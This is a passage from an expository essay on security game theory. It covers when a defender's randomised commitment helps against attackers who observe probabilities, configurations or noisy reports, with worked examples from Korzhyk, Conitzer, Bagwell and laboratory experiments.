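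Their smallest example has two separate routes to two different targets, and one perfect sensor. An undetected attack on either target gives the attacker 3 and the defender −1, and a detected attack gives the attacker −1 and the defender 1. If the attacker sees the sensor, it attacks only along the other route, so the defender gets −1. If a coin toss decides where the sensor goes and the attacker can't see the result, an attack along either route is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 to the attacker on average, so it uses both. One attack is detected and the other isn't, so the defender gets 0 and the attacker gets 2 instead of 3. Hiding the sensor leads to more attacks, but the defender still benefits because it detects one of them.

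When attackers have to pass several sensors, knowing how often each spot has one may not be enough. In another of their examples, an intruder must get through two stages, each with a left and a right branch. The defender watches both left branches half the time and both right branches the other half. The route that goes left twice is therefore clear half the time, as is the one that goes right twice, while an intruder who switches sides always gets caught. An intruder who knew only that each branch is watched half the time might expect each of the four routes to be clear a quarter of the time. The attacker in the standard model knows the probabilities of complete deployments, which are harder to learn than the coverage probability of each spot.

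Hiding the draw also makes the attacker's planning harder. An attacker who sees the configuration can find the best route quickly with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method. Lin and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard for an attacker who knows only the probabilities. A natural shortcut is to find the best routes against each possible configuration and choose among them. In 3,000 tests, this shortcut found a best response only 53.8% of the time. In the remaining cases, the attacker needed a compromise route that was not the best reply to any single configuration. But a better search, which considered up to eight more candidate routes per target, found a best response in 99.2% of 1,000 cases, so a defender of a small network should not rely on this difficulty.

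The defender's problem is NP-hard whether the attacker sees the configuration or only the probabilities, so Lin and colleagues also developed approximate methods. When the attacker sees the configuration, their method fell short of the optimum by an average of 3.64% of the defender's payoff range over 3,500 cases, and by 48% in the worst case. For games with mixed strategies, the defender's payoff differed from that in the fully solved game by an average of 0.433% of the range when the attacker observed the probabilities, and by 0.466% in the simultaneous game. These percentages measure the accuracy of the algorithms, not how much a defender would gain on a real network by hiding which configuration was drawn.

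### How quickly knowledge goes out of date

Many defences are neither as short-lived as a daily patrol nor as permanent as a neglected server. What matters for them is whether the attacker can act before the set-up changes. Kouam and Rass derive a formula that helps here. The defender in their model returns at random moments, λ_D times a day on average if we measure time in days, and the intruder completes λ steps a day on average, also at random moments. Whatever has happened so far, the next event is an attack step with probability λ/(λ + λ_D). An intruder who needs n steps needs n such events in a row, so the probability of finishing before the defender returns is

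(λ/(λ + λ_D))ⁿ.

If the intruder carries out attack steps at a rate of two a day and the defender visits once a day, the intruder has a 2/3 chance of completing each step in time. A two-step attack therefore has a 44.4% chance of success, and a five-step attack has a 13.2% chance.

The same formula applies to moving target defence if λ_D is the rate at which the defender redraws the configuration and n is the number of steps between seeing the configuration and completing the attack. Take the two equal servers again, with an attack that needs five steps at two steps a day. The attacker sees where the sensor is, starts attacking the other server and does not look again. Let s be the probability that the defender has not redrawn the sensor's position by the time the attack is complete. If the defender has redrawn it, the attack has a 1/2 chance of success, so the overall probability of success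 is s + (1 − s)/2.

| Average time between redraws | Chance of no redraw before the attack lands | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 92% | 96% |
| 1 day | 13% | 57% |
| 1 hour | less than 0.001% | 50% |

With monthly redraws, the attacker might as well be looking at a permanent set-up. With hourly redraws, the standard model is almost exactly right, because seeing the current position is worth practically nothing. (The figures assume that the intervals between redraws vary at random as in the formula. A fixed timetable would give different ones.)

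If the attacker can check the sensor's position again just before the last step, the attacker has to complete only that step before the next redraw. With daily redraws, this raises the chance of success from 57% to 83%. A defender should therefore compare the time between redraws with the time from the attacker's last look to the attack, which may be much shorter than the whole intrusion.

Redrawing every hour may be impractical. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) says each reconfiguration effectively resets the attacker's information, but warns that frequent changes can degrade the service and consume resources, while infrequent ones leave the system vulnerable. *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence* (2025) likewise treats the frequency of changes as a balance between security and performance, against attackers who conduct reconnaissance continuously. A system that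 can change only once a month gets little of the benefit that a model with a hidden draw predicts.

A change resets the attacker's knowledge completely only if the new configuration does not depend on the old one. In the moving target model of Cheng and colleagues, it can, so an attacker who knows the defender's rule can use the old configuration to better predict the new one.

### Watching a patrol in progress

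Patrols raise the same problem when they are easy to see. In *Adversarial Patrolling Games*, Vorobeychik, An and Tambe (2012) point out that the Stackelberg models behind deployed security systems assumed the attacker knew how often each target was covered, but not where the patrol was at any given moment. They doubted that this assumption suited the United States Coast Guard, whose boats can be quite conspicuous. A terrorist group could learn the general pattern of the patrols and also look out of a window to see where the boat is.

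In their model, the patrol moves from target to target in steps, following a map of permitted moves. At each step the attacker sees the patrol's position and knows the probabilities of its future moves, but not the next move itself. The attacker then either waits or attacks any target. The defence stops the attack only if the patrol is at that target one step later. A discount factor makes later success worth less to an impatient attacker.

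An attacker can gain a lot by seeing where a patrol boat is now. Suppose a harbour has three equally valuable piers in a row, and the boat spends a third of its time at each. An attacker who knows only this succeeds with probability 2/3. But if the boat can move only to a neighbouring pier in one step, it cannot get from one end to the other in time to stop an attack. An attacker who can see the boat can therefore wait until it is at either end, attack the opposite pier and succeed every time.

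If the boat could reach any pier in one step and chose among the three at random each time, its current position would give no clue to its next one. The attacker would still succeed with probability 2/3, even with a clear view of the boat. Observing the actual deployment therefore harms the defender to the extent that it helps the attacker predict where the defence will be at the time of the attack. A slow patrol and a rarely changed firewall are both predictable.

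### Defences that are only partly visible

Organisations often combine visible security measures with hidden ones. Conitzer models this by grouping the defender's pure strategies so that the attacker can tell the groups apart but not the strategies within a group. For example, a guard might stand at a visible post or at one of two hidden ones. Over time, the attacker can learn how often the guard is at the visible post, but not how the guard divides the remaining time between the hidden posts.

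The defender can therefore commit to how often it uses each group of strategies, but not to which strategies it uses within a group. If the defender would gain by secretly switching to another strategy in the same group, the attacker will expect it to do so. Conitzer illustrates this with a general game in which the row player has the defender's role. The column player chooses L or R, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

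| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| b | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| c | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| d | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

If the column player cannot observe anything, the row player always plays a, because it gives a higher payoff than any other row against both L and R. The column player replies with R, and the row player gets 2. If the column player can learn the full mixture, the row player commits to playing a and b with probability 1/2 each. The column player is then willing to choose L, and the row player gets 6.5.

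Suppose instead that the column player cannot tell a from b or c from d. The commitment to b is no longer credible, because the row player always gains by secretly playing a instead. The row player can still show the column player how often it uses the pair c and d. Its best option is to play a and d half the time each, while the column player chooses L and R equally often. Against that reply, c and d both give the row player 2.5, so it has no reason to secretly replace d with c. Playing a would yield 4.5, but the column player would eventually notice if the row player used a more often. The row player averages 3.5, more than with no observation and much less than with full observation.

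Greater visibility never harms the row player in Conitzer's model, but it greatly harmed the defender of the six-node network. The results differ because of when the opponent sees each choice. Conitzer's column player learns from earlier days how often the row player uses each group, but does not see today's choice before replying. Visible past behaviour makes a commitment credible, but an attacker who sees the current deployment before attacking can avoid it.

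It is hard to say in general how much of a defence must be visible for commitment to work. Conitzer constructs games with payoffs between 0 and 1 in which hiding the difference between any two of the leader's strategies cuts the leader's payoff from nearly 1 to nearly 0. In other games, the leader gets 0 when all its strategies look alike to the follower, but nearly 1 as soon as the follower can distinguish any two groups of them. Conitzer also solved randomly generated games, using a version of the model in which a trusted mediator can send the players private signals. On average, most of the value of commitment came from letting the follower distinguish two groups of strategies instead of seeing them all as alike. This is encouraging for defenders who can show only part of what they do, but random payoffs lack the structure of security games.

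## When does it make no difference whether the attacker observes the defence?

The company with two servers should put its sensor on A with probability 2/3 whether or not the attacker can find out the probabilities. Only the attacker's reply and the company's expected loss differ. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in a large class of security games, the defender's best commitment is also an equilibrium strategy of the simultaneous game, so a defender who doesn't know which game it is playing can use the same strategy in both. Their results compare an attacker who knows the coverage probabilities with one who observes nothing, and do not cover an attacker who sees the actual deployment.

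### Keeping the attacker's best payoff low

For any mixed strategy x, let E(x) be the attacker's payoff from a best response, which is the largest A(x, t) over all targets t. A minimax strategy minimises E(x), and E\* is the minimum. The maximin strategy described earlier instead maximises the defender's own worst payoff. In the server example, an attacker who faces coverage p on A expects 3 − 4p from attacking A and 2p − 1 from attacking B. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at p = 2/3, so E\* = 1/3.

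If the attacker hits only one target, the defender's Nash strategies are exactly its minimax strategies, which minimise the attacker's best possible payoff. This is surprising because a defender in the simultaneous game wants a high payoff for itself and has no direct interest in what the attacker gets. The two aims are the same in a zero-sum game, and the proof turns every such security game into a zero-sum game with the same equilibrium defences.

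The zero-sum version keeps the attacker's payoffs and gives the defender their negatives. Write ΔD(t) = D⁺(t) − D⁻(t) for what the defender gains from covering t if the attack falls there, and ΔA(t) = A⁻(t) − A⁺(t) for what the attacker loses. If the attacker hits t with probability y(t) in the original game, let the attacker in the zero-sum version hit it with probability

ȳ(t) = λ · y(t) · ΔD(t) / ΔA(t),

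where λ is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The attacker's payoffs are the same in both games, and ȳ gives positive probability to the same targets as y. With one attack, a mixture is a best response if and only if every target in it gives the attacker the maximum payoff, so y is a best response to x exactly when ȳ is.

For the defender, suppose it switches from a strategy with coverage p′(t) to one with coverage p(t). In the original game, its gain against y is

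Σ y(t) · (p(t) − p′(t)) · ΔD(t).

In the zero-sum version, its gain against ȳ is

Σ ȳ(t) · (p(t) − p′(t)) · ΔA(t) = λ · Σ y(t) · (p(t) − p′(t)) · ΔD(t),

because ΔA(t) cancels. Since λ is positive, a switch that helps the defender in one game also helps it in the other. A pair (x, y) is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the original game exactly when (x, ȳ) is one of the zero-sum version. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that the defender's Nash strategies in a zero-sum game are its minimax strategies. These are also the minimax strategies of the original game, where the attacker's payoffs are the same.

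In the server example, the attacker's equilibrium probabilities are 1/4 for A and 3/4 for B. The ratio ΔD/ΔA is 3/4 for A and 1/2 for B, so the rescaled probabilities, which the attacker uses in the zero-sum version, are 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B. The company covers A with probability 2/3 in both versions.

### It does not matter which equilibrium the attacker has in mind

Many games have several equilibria, and players can do badly if each plays a strategy from a different one. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, but they crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Korzhyk and colleagues show that security games with one attack do not have this problem, because any equilibrium strategy of the defender forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the attacker. Zero-sum games are known to have this property, called interchangeability,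 and the rescaling carries it over to these security games.

The attacker's payoff is E\* in every equilibrium, but the defender's can vary. In one of their examples, the defender's only equilibrium strategy is to always guard the first of two targets, which leaves the attacker indifferent between them. The defender gets 1 if the attacker always hits the guarded target, but only 2/3 if the attacker hits it with probability 2/3 and the other target with probability 1/3. Both are equilibria, and the defender should guard the first target in either case.

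### From equilibrium to commitment

The defender's best commitment need not be a minimax strategy. To guarantee that it is, Korzhyk and colleagues require that a resource able to cover a set of targets at the same time (a schedule) can also cover any subset of them. For example, a guard who can watch two doors must also be able to watch just one. Under this condition, every optimal commitment is a minimax strategy and so also a Nash strategy.

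The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal commitment x gives the attacker an expected payoff E(x) greater than E\*. The favourites are the targets that give the attacker this payoff when attacked.

1. Take any minimax strategy. It keeps every target's payoff to the attacker at or below E\*, so it covers each favourite more than x does.
2. Reduce the coverage of the favourites until each pays the attacker very slightly more than E\*, and leave the other targets alone. The condition on schedules makes this possible.
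3. The attacker still chooses one of the favourites, since no other target pays more than E\*.
4. Each favourite still has more coverage than under x, because it pays the attacker less than E(x). The defender is therefore better off than with x, which contradicts the assumption that x was optimal.

The theorem concerns what the defender should do, not what it will get, which can still depend on whether the attacker observes the probabilities.

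### When there is only one right answer

Korzhyk and colleagues obtain a stronger result when the defender's resources are identical and each can cover any single target. If no target pays the attacker exactly E\* when covered, the defender has only one minimax strategy, which is also its only Nash strategy and its only optimal commitment. The coverage of each target is

p(t) = (A⁻(t) − E\*) / (A⁻(t) − A⁺(t)) if A⁻(t) is at least E\*, and 0 otherwise.

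For server A this gives (3 − 1/3)/4 = 2/3. The condition about E\* rules out cases where the defender has coverage left over. If the attacker can get E\* from a target that the defender always covers, adding coverage to other targets cannot reduce the attacker's best payoff, and the defender may be able to place the remaining coverage in several ways.

The formula does not include the defender's payoffs, so an attacker who cannot observe the defence can work out the coverage without knowing them. In the simplest games, this weakens one argument for the leader-follower model, which is that attackers in a simultaneous game need to know the defender's payoffs.

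If, in addition, no uncovered target gives the attacker a payoff of exactly E\*, the attacker also has a unique equilibrium strategy, in which it attacks each target worth attacking with a probability proportional to 1/ΔD(t). For the two servers, the ratio is 1/3 to 1, so the probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4, as before. Attacks are most likely where coverage makes the least difference to the defender, because the defender would otherwise be unwilling to divide its resources as the equilibrium requires.

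The airport checkpoints fit these conditions because each checkpoint covers one road, and Korzhyk and colleagues treat ARMOR as a leading example. However, the deployed system allowed for several types of adversary with different payoffs, and Korzhyk and colleagues exclude such games from their analysis. Their theorem therefore covers only a simpler version of the checkpoint problem, with a single known adversary.

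### When a resource has to cover several targets together

Without the condition on schedules, the best commitment and the equilibrium strategy can be very different. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with four targets and these payoffs:

| Target | Defender if covered | Defender if uncovered | Attacker if covered | Attacker if uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 | 4 |
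| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The defender has one resource, which covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. It would much rather the attacker chose target 1 than target 2. Suppose the defender covers the first pair with probability q and the attacker knows this. The attacker then expects 5 − 3q from target 1 and 4 − q from target 2, which are equal at q = 1/2. The defender should therefore set q at 1/2, the highest value at which the attacker is still willing to attack target 1. The defender's payoff is then 9 + 1/2 = 9.5.

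In the simultaneous game the attacker never chooses target 3 or 4, because they give it at most 1 and target 2 gives it at least 3. The defender therefore has no reason to cover them and always covers the first pair. The attacker then gets 2 from target 1 and 3 from target 2, so it attacks target 2 and the defender gets −2. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that changing the numbers can make the gap between the two payoffs arbitrarily large.

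Now suppose the resource could also cover target 2 alone. The defender could cover both targets 2/3 of the time and target 2 alone 1/3 of the time. The attacker then gets 3 from either target, and the defender gets about 9.67 if the attacker chooses target 1. Because the schedules now meet the theorem's condition, this mixture is also a Nash strategy. The defender's payoffs still differ between the two games, however, because in the simultaneous game the attacker still hits target 2 and the defender still gets −2.

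The modified game also shows why a defender should not play just any Nash strategy. Covering both targets all the time is a Nash strategy, but an attacker who observes it hits target 2, and the defender gets −2 instead of about 9.67. Korzhyk (2013) notes in *Security Games* that optimal commitments are Nash strategies in these games, but the converse does not always hold. A defender who is unsure whether the attacker is watching should therefore compute the best commitment.

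The air marshals do not meet the condition, because they have to fly complete tours. Korzhyk and colleagues consider whether a marshal could act as an ordinary passenger on one leg of a tour. The marshal would have to commit to not intervening in a hijacking on that flight, and the attacker would have to believe this, which is hard to arrange.

### When the attacker can hit several targets

Terrorists sometimes attack several places at once, as they did in the United States on 11 September 2001 and in Mumbai in 2008. The equivalence can then fail even when every resource covers a single target. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with one defensive resource and an attacker who hits two of three targets:

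| Target | Defender if covered | Defender if uncovered | Attacker if covered | Attacker if uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −11 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 2 |

An attack on target 1 is a disaster for the defender whether or not the target has cover, so the defender mainly wants to deter it. If the attacker observes the probabilities, the defender should cover the targets with probabilities 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Each target then pays the attacker 5/3, and with ties going the defender's way the attacks fall on targets 2 and 3. The defender expects −3 + 3 × 1/6 = −2.5 from each, or −5 in total. (A caption in the paper gives the commitment as covering target 1 all the time. That also deters an attack on target 1, but it leaves the other two open and yields −6.)

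In the simultaneous game the defender cannot influence the attacker's choice, so it asks only where coverage would reduce the damage most. Covering target 1 saves at most 1. The attacker has two attacks and can use only one of them on target 1, so at least one of the other targets suffers an attack with probability 1/2 or more. Covering that target saves at least 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. The defender therefore never covers target 1, and the attacker always hits it. The defender covers targets 2 and 3 half the time each, and the attacker's other attack falls on each of them half the time. The defender's payoff is

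−11 + 1/2 × (−1.5) + 1/2 × (−1.5) = −12.5.

The rescaling argument fails here because an attacker with two attacks must also hit a target for certain if it yields more than all the others. In this equilibrium the attack probabilities are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, and the ratios ΔD/ΔA are 1/2, 3/2 and 3/2. Rescaling gives 1/2, 3/4 and 3/4. In the zero-sum version, the attacker would then hit the uncovered target 1 only half the time, which cannot be a best response because target 1 yields 3 and the other targets yield 1.

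*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* gives a condition that avoids this problem. If ΔD(t)/ΔA(t) is the same for every target, the rescaling leaves the attacker's probabilities unchanged, and the defender's Nash strategies are minimax strategies again, however many targets the attacker hits. The best commitment may still differ from the Nash strategies, but Lin and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much more it can give the defender. If the defender's payoffs are also the attacker's multiplied by a negative constant, the limit is zero, so the defender's best strategy and payoff are the same whether or not the attacker observes the probabilities.

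Even in that case, it matters whether the attacker sees the actual configuration. Lin and colleagues checked three small games in which the defender had chosen the best configuration to show the attacker. If the attack had stayed the same, the defender could have gained 8, 5 and 8 by switching to another configuration, so the visible configuration and the attacker's reply to it did not form a Nash equilibrium in any of the games.

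Some of the earlier results still hold when the attacker can make multiple attacks. Korzhyk proves that Nash equilibria remain interchangeable and gives a fast method for finding one. The method starts with a defender who has no resources and adds them gradually, adjusting both sides' probabilities to keep the strategies in equilibrium. Finding the best commitment, however, becomes NP-hard, whereas in ordinary two-player games it is easier than finding a Nash equilibrium.

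However, the defender can no longer rely on a minimax strategy. If the attacker hits both of two targets, the defender should cover the one where coverage helps the defender most, but a minimax strategy covers the one where coverage hurts the attacker most, which may be the other target.

Even when the attacker can attack several targets, the defender's best strategy may be the same whether or not the attacker observes it. If all targets are alike, for example, the defender should cover them equally in either case. Korzhyk and colleagues construct examples in which allowing a second attack changes only the best commitment, only the Nash strategy, or both. There is no simple rule for adjusting a defence designed for one attack.

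### How often the strategies differ in random games

Korzhyk and colleagues used random games to find out how often the equivalence fails when its conditions do not hold. They varied the number of attacks, defensive resources and schedules, as well as the number of targets each schedule covered (one, two or three), and generated 1,000 games with ten targets for each combination. Payoffs were random whole numbers between −10 and 10, chosen so that coverage helped the defender and hurt the attacker. For each game, they computed an optimal commitment, then used a linear program to look for an attacker's mixed strategy that would form a Nash equilibrium with it.

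With one attack and schedules of one target, such a mixture always existed, as the theorem guarantees. With one attack and larger schedules, the commitment was not a Nash strategy in some games, generally fewer than 6%. These exceptions disappeared as the number of available schedules grew. Korzhyk and colleagues find this encouraging for the air marshals, who have many schedules relative to the number of flights, most of them covering two flights.

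Multiple attacks had a much larger effect. With two or three attacks, the best commitment was not a Nash strategy in many games, across a wide range of the other settings. The share of such games rose especially steeply between one attack and two.

These counts of games don't measure how much a defender loses when the strategies differ. The four-target example shows that the loss can be large. The experiments also used defender payoffs that were unrelated to the attacker's, whereas an asset that is valuable to its owner is often valuable to a thief. That would make real games closer to zero-sum, where the strategies coincide, so the experiments may overstate how often they differ. However, real schedules are not random, and an organisation may have only a few to choose from.

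### How well cyber models fit the conditions

Some models of computer security satisfy the conditions almost exactly. *Game Theory Meets Information Security Management*, by Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues, studies how system administrators should divide their time. Each target has a baseline level of protection, which an administrator can raise to best practice. For example, a spam filter might stop 60% of junk email when nobody looks after it and 90% when an administrator does. Any administrator can work on any target, and the attacker chooses one target. In the model, the attacker neither knows the allocation nor conducts surveillance.

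Fielder and colleagues use the same rescaling to prove that the Nash defence is a minimax strategy. When the uniqueness condition also holds, their advice is the same whether or not they assume surveillance, because an attacker who learned the probabilities would face the same defence.

They also conclude that the defence is optimal whatever the attacker does, which is too strong. A minimax strategy limits the attacker's gain, and this limits the defender's loss only if the two are proportional. (They do assume that both sides value targets in similar proportions.) The company with two servers, for example, gets its best guarantee by covering A three-quarters of the time, not the minimax two-thirds.

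Their model fits this closely partly because it leaves out links between defensive actions. In practice, one control often protects many assets. In *Cybersecurity Games and Investments*, Panaousis, Fielder and colleagues match six common controls to twelve types of software weakness. Penetration testing, in which friendly experts try to break in, helps against ten of them, malware defences against four, and tighter control of administrator accounts against three. Because each of these controls covers several weaknesses, they resemble the air marshals' tours more than the airport's checkpoints.

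Covering only part of a schedule is easier in software than in air travel, since an administrator can simply exclude one server from a vulnerability scan. Other controls are harder to divide, such as a sensor on a shared link that monitors traffic to every machine behind it. Even when a company can leave a gap, it has the same problem as the marshal posing as a passenger. If the company loses nothing by scanning the extra server, attackers have little reason to believe that it will leave that server out. The random games also suggest that exceptions are more common when there are few schedules, as in a small firm with half a dozen controls.

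Panaousis and colleagues avoid the difficulty by restricting the payoffs. In their games, the attacker's payoff rises in a fixed proportion as the defender's falls, so the games are equivalent to zero-sum games. The defender's commitment and equilibrium strategies are therefore the same, regardless of how the controls overlap.

The restriction is convenient but hard to reconcile with some of their own figures. They give the outer part of the network the highest score for damage to reputation, because everyone can see a defaced website, and the innermost part the highest score for lost data. A criminal who sells stolen data gains from the data loss but little from the damage to reputation. If the attackers are such criminals, their gains are not a fixed multiple of the company's losses, and the equivalence no longer follows.

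Connections between machines cause a further problem. According to Clanin and Bhattacharya (2022), in *Additive Security Games*, most models assume additivity, meaning that each side's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from the targets attacked. Wang and Shroff (2017), in *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources*, object that models that assume additivity or allow only one attack miss dependencies between targets in complex networks. For instance, an attacker who steals an administrator's password from one server may gain access to several others. The value of the first server then depends on what the attacker does next, so the company cannot add up the losses server by server.

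Observation may still make no difference when an intrusion has many steps. Lin and colleagues show that if the attacker follows one route to one target, the attacker's equilibrium payoff is still the minimax value E\*, even when several sensors lie along the route. But the best commitment may not be a minimax strategy, because one sensor can watch many routes and so acts like a schedule. Bottlenecks can also make observation irrelevant when an attacker who sees the sensors still cannot avoid them, as with the MiR100 robot.

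Criminals also often use the same tools against many victims. If an attacker will hit everything it can reach, and the risk of getting caught does not deter it, observation makes no difference. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that an attacker with as many attacks as there are targets has only one strategy, so a commitment cannot change what it does. A company that faces an indiscriminate worm should protect the machines where protection saves it the most, whether or not the worm's author has studied its network. Observation matters more when an intruder can take several of the company's assets but has to choose among them, as in the example with three targets.

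If the victims are separate organisations, an attack on one does not directly use up another's defences. A single company can then treat the attacker as having one attack, provided that the attacker goes after only one of its assets. But a defence that deters an attacker may send them to another company. *Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders* (Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge, 2018) observes that much of the research considers only one defender. The theorems above also show only what one defender should do on its own, not how its choice affects its neighbours' defences.

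## Does the defender's advantage survive if observation is noisy or costly?

Most attackers know something about the coverage probabilities but don't know them exactly. They misread a scan, rely on an old document, or decide that looking further isn't worth the trouble. Bagwell (1995) argues in *Commitment and observability in games* that even a slight chance of error in what the follower observes eliminates the leader's first-mover advantage.

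### A report that is right 99% of the time

In Bagwell's example, two firms each choose between two levels of output, S for Stackelberg and C for Cournot, whose model has firms choose simultaneously. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) gives the payoffs, with the leader's first.

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

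Whatever the follower does, the leader gets one unit more from C than from S. In the simultaneous game the leader therefore plays C, the follower's best response is C, and both get 4. If the follower can see the leader's choice, the leader does better with S, because the follower then replies with S and the leader gets 5. The first-mover advantage is therefore 1.

Now suppose the follower sees only a report of the leader's choice, which is right 99% of the time, and both sides expect the leader to play S. If the report is C, the follower concludes that it is wrong and still plays S. But if the follower plays S whatever the report, the leader can switch to C and get 6 instead of 5. A follower who understands this will not expect S. The only equilibrium in pure strategies is for the leader to play C and the follower to play C regardless of the report, as in the simultaneous game. The same is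 true if the report is right 99.9999% of the time.

A follower who believed every report would restore the advantage. The leader would then expect 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 3 = 4.98 from S and 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 6 = 4.02 from C, and would choose S. But if the leader always plays S, a follower who believes a report of C gets 1 instead of the 2 from ignoring it. The commitment fails because a follower who is already certain of the leader's choice has no reason to act on the report.

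### A mixed equilibrium close to the original one

Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies, as van Damme and Hurkens (1997) pointed out in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*. They prove that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. With a 99% accurate report, this equilibrium works as follows.

1. A follower who thinks the leader played S with probability b expects 2b + 3(1 − b) from S and b + 4(1 − b) from C. These are equal at b = 1/2.
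2. The leader plays S with probability 0.99. A report of C then has two equally likely explanations: the leader played S and the report is wrong (0.99 × 0.01), or the leader played C and the report is right (0.01 × 0.99). The follower is therefore indifferent after a report of C. After a report of S, the follower is almost sure that it is true and plays S.
3. After a report of C, the follower plays S with a probability z that makes the leader indifferent too. The leader expects 3 + 2(0.99 + 0.01z) from S and 4 + 2(0.01 + 0.99z) from C, which are equal at z = 24/49, or about 0.49.

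The leader's payoff is about 4.99, almost the full 5. Because the leader occasionally plays C, the follower has a reason to take the report seriously, which makes it worthwhile for the leader to play S the rest of the time.

Turocy computed all the equilibria for different levels of accuracy and found that this equilibrium exists as long as the report is right at least 75% of the time. The threshold follows from the payoffs. Playing S lowers the leader's payoff by 1, and the leader gains 2 if the follower plays S instead of C. Playing S is therefore worthwhile only if it makes the follower at least 50 percentage points more likely to play S. If the report is right with probability a, playing S instead of C raises the probability of a report of S by 2a − 1, which is at least 1/2 when a is at least 3/4.

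| Accuracy of the report | How often the leader plays S | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | always | 5 |
| 99% | 99% | 4.99 |
| 90% | 90% | 4.88 |
| 75% | 25% to 75% | 4.5 |
| 50% | never | 4 |

(The table shows the best equilibrium for the leader at each level.)

With 99% accuracy, however, the noisy game also has Bagwell's pure equilibrium and a third one in which the leader plays S only 1% of the time and gets about 4.01. Van Damme and Hurkens also propose a theory of how rational players would choose among the three, under which they would choose the one that is best for the leader. In *Loss of Commitment*, Schlag and Oechsler instead studied how play would develop if people gradually learned or imitated what worked. Only one of the processes they analysed always led to the Stackelberg outcome. The rest allowed the players to end up at C, and in typical cases C was the only long-run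 result.

For games with more players, *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that small noise normally leaves at least one of the original equilibrium outcomes approximately intact. The result assumes that the payoffs contain no special coincidences, so it may not apply to a security game in which several targets are worth exactly the same.

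### What happened in the laboratory

Theory alone does not determine which equilibrium people would reach. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with 120 students at Humboldt University in Berlin. The game had the same structure as Bagwell's, and the leader earned 4.80 German marks at the Stackelberg outcome and 3.20 at the Cournot outcome. The students were split into three groups of 40, half of them leaders and half followers, and played five rounds, each against a different anonymous opponent.

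In the groups with noise, the leader put the choice inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The number determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the opposite on the outside. The follower read the outside, decided, and then opened the envelope. What the experimenters wrote was right 99% of the time in one group and 90% in another, while a third group saw the leaders' choices directly. Another 22 students later played ten rounds in which the writing on the envelope was right 90% of the time.

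| Accuracy of the report | Leaders playing S in the first round | Leaders playing S in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 90%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Bagwell's pure equilibrium described the first round fairly well when the noise was at 10%, but it failed once the students had some experience. It predicts that followers will ignore the report and play C. In fact, followers who received a report of S played C in only 16 of 212 cases. Most of them treated the report as true, and the leaders learned to rely on this. (Huck and Müller suspect that the leaders who could be seen perfectly drifted away from S in later rounds because they were bored.)

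The last rounds were statistically consistent with the mixed equilibrium, in which leaders play S 99% or 90% of the time. But this is weak evidence, because the samples were small and very few followers received a report of C. In a follow-up experiment, Müller's *The quality of the signal matters* found that the results came from the accuracy of the reports, not from the followers' knowledge that the leader had moved first.

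The students had information that intruders and defenders usually lack. The followers knew exactly how accurate their reports were, and everyone learned the true result after each round. A company rarely finds out what an attacker believed about its defences, so it has less chance to learn whether a visible commitment is working.

### When the follower has to pay to look

Reconnaissance takes time and can expose the attacker, so an attacker who could observe a defence accurately may choose not to. The reasoning is close to Bagwell's. A follower who can predict the leader's choice gains nothing by checking it, and so will not check if doing so takes even slight effort or risk. A leader who expects not to be observed then plays as in the simultaneous game.

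Mixing can again preserve the leader's advantage. Suppose the follower in Bagwell's example can pay 0.01 to see the leader's choice perfectly. In one equilibrium, the leader plays S 99% of the time, and the follower looks half the time and otherwise plays S without looking. The leader gets 5 from S. From C, it gets 4 if the follower looks and 6 if not, which also averages 5. The follower gains 1 from looking when the leader has played C, so a 1% chance of C makes looking worth exactly the 0.01 it costs. The leader therefore keeps the entire first-mover advantage. Mixing stops working if looking costs more than 0.5, the most that the information can be worth to the follower in this game.

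In some games, the leader cannot credibly mix. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, study contests in which two sides spend effort to win a prize, such as lobbying groups competing over a law. Each side can choose any amount of effort, and under their assumptions one amount is always best for the leader given what it expects the follower to do. Because the leader would always prefer that amount to any other, the follower never pays to look, and any observation cost, however small, eliminates the value of commitment. The same happens if the players choose when to move and can see for free whether the other has acted, but must pay to learn how much effort it made. In *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013), Morgan and Várdy extend the result to many standard models of competing firms. They also find that commitment regains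 its value if the players are not fully rational.

In tournaments, by contrast, the leader keeps its full advantage if the cost of observing is low enough. Morgan and Várdy use "tournament" for a game in which the follower observes the result of the leader's effort, which depends partly on luck. A long jumper, for example, sees how far a rival jumped but not how hard the rival tried. Even a follower who knows the leader's plan perfectly can't work out the result from it, so observing is still worthwhile.

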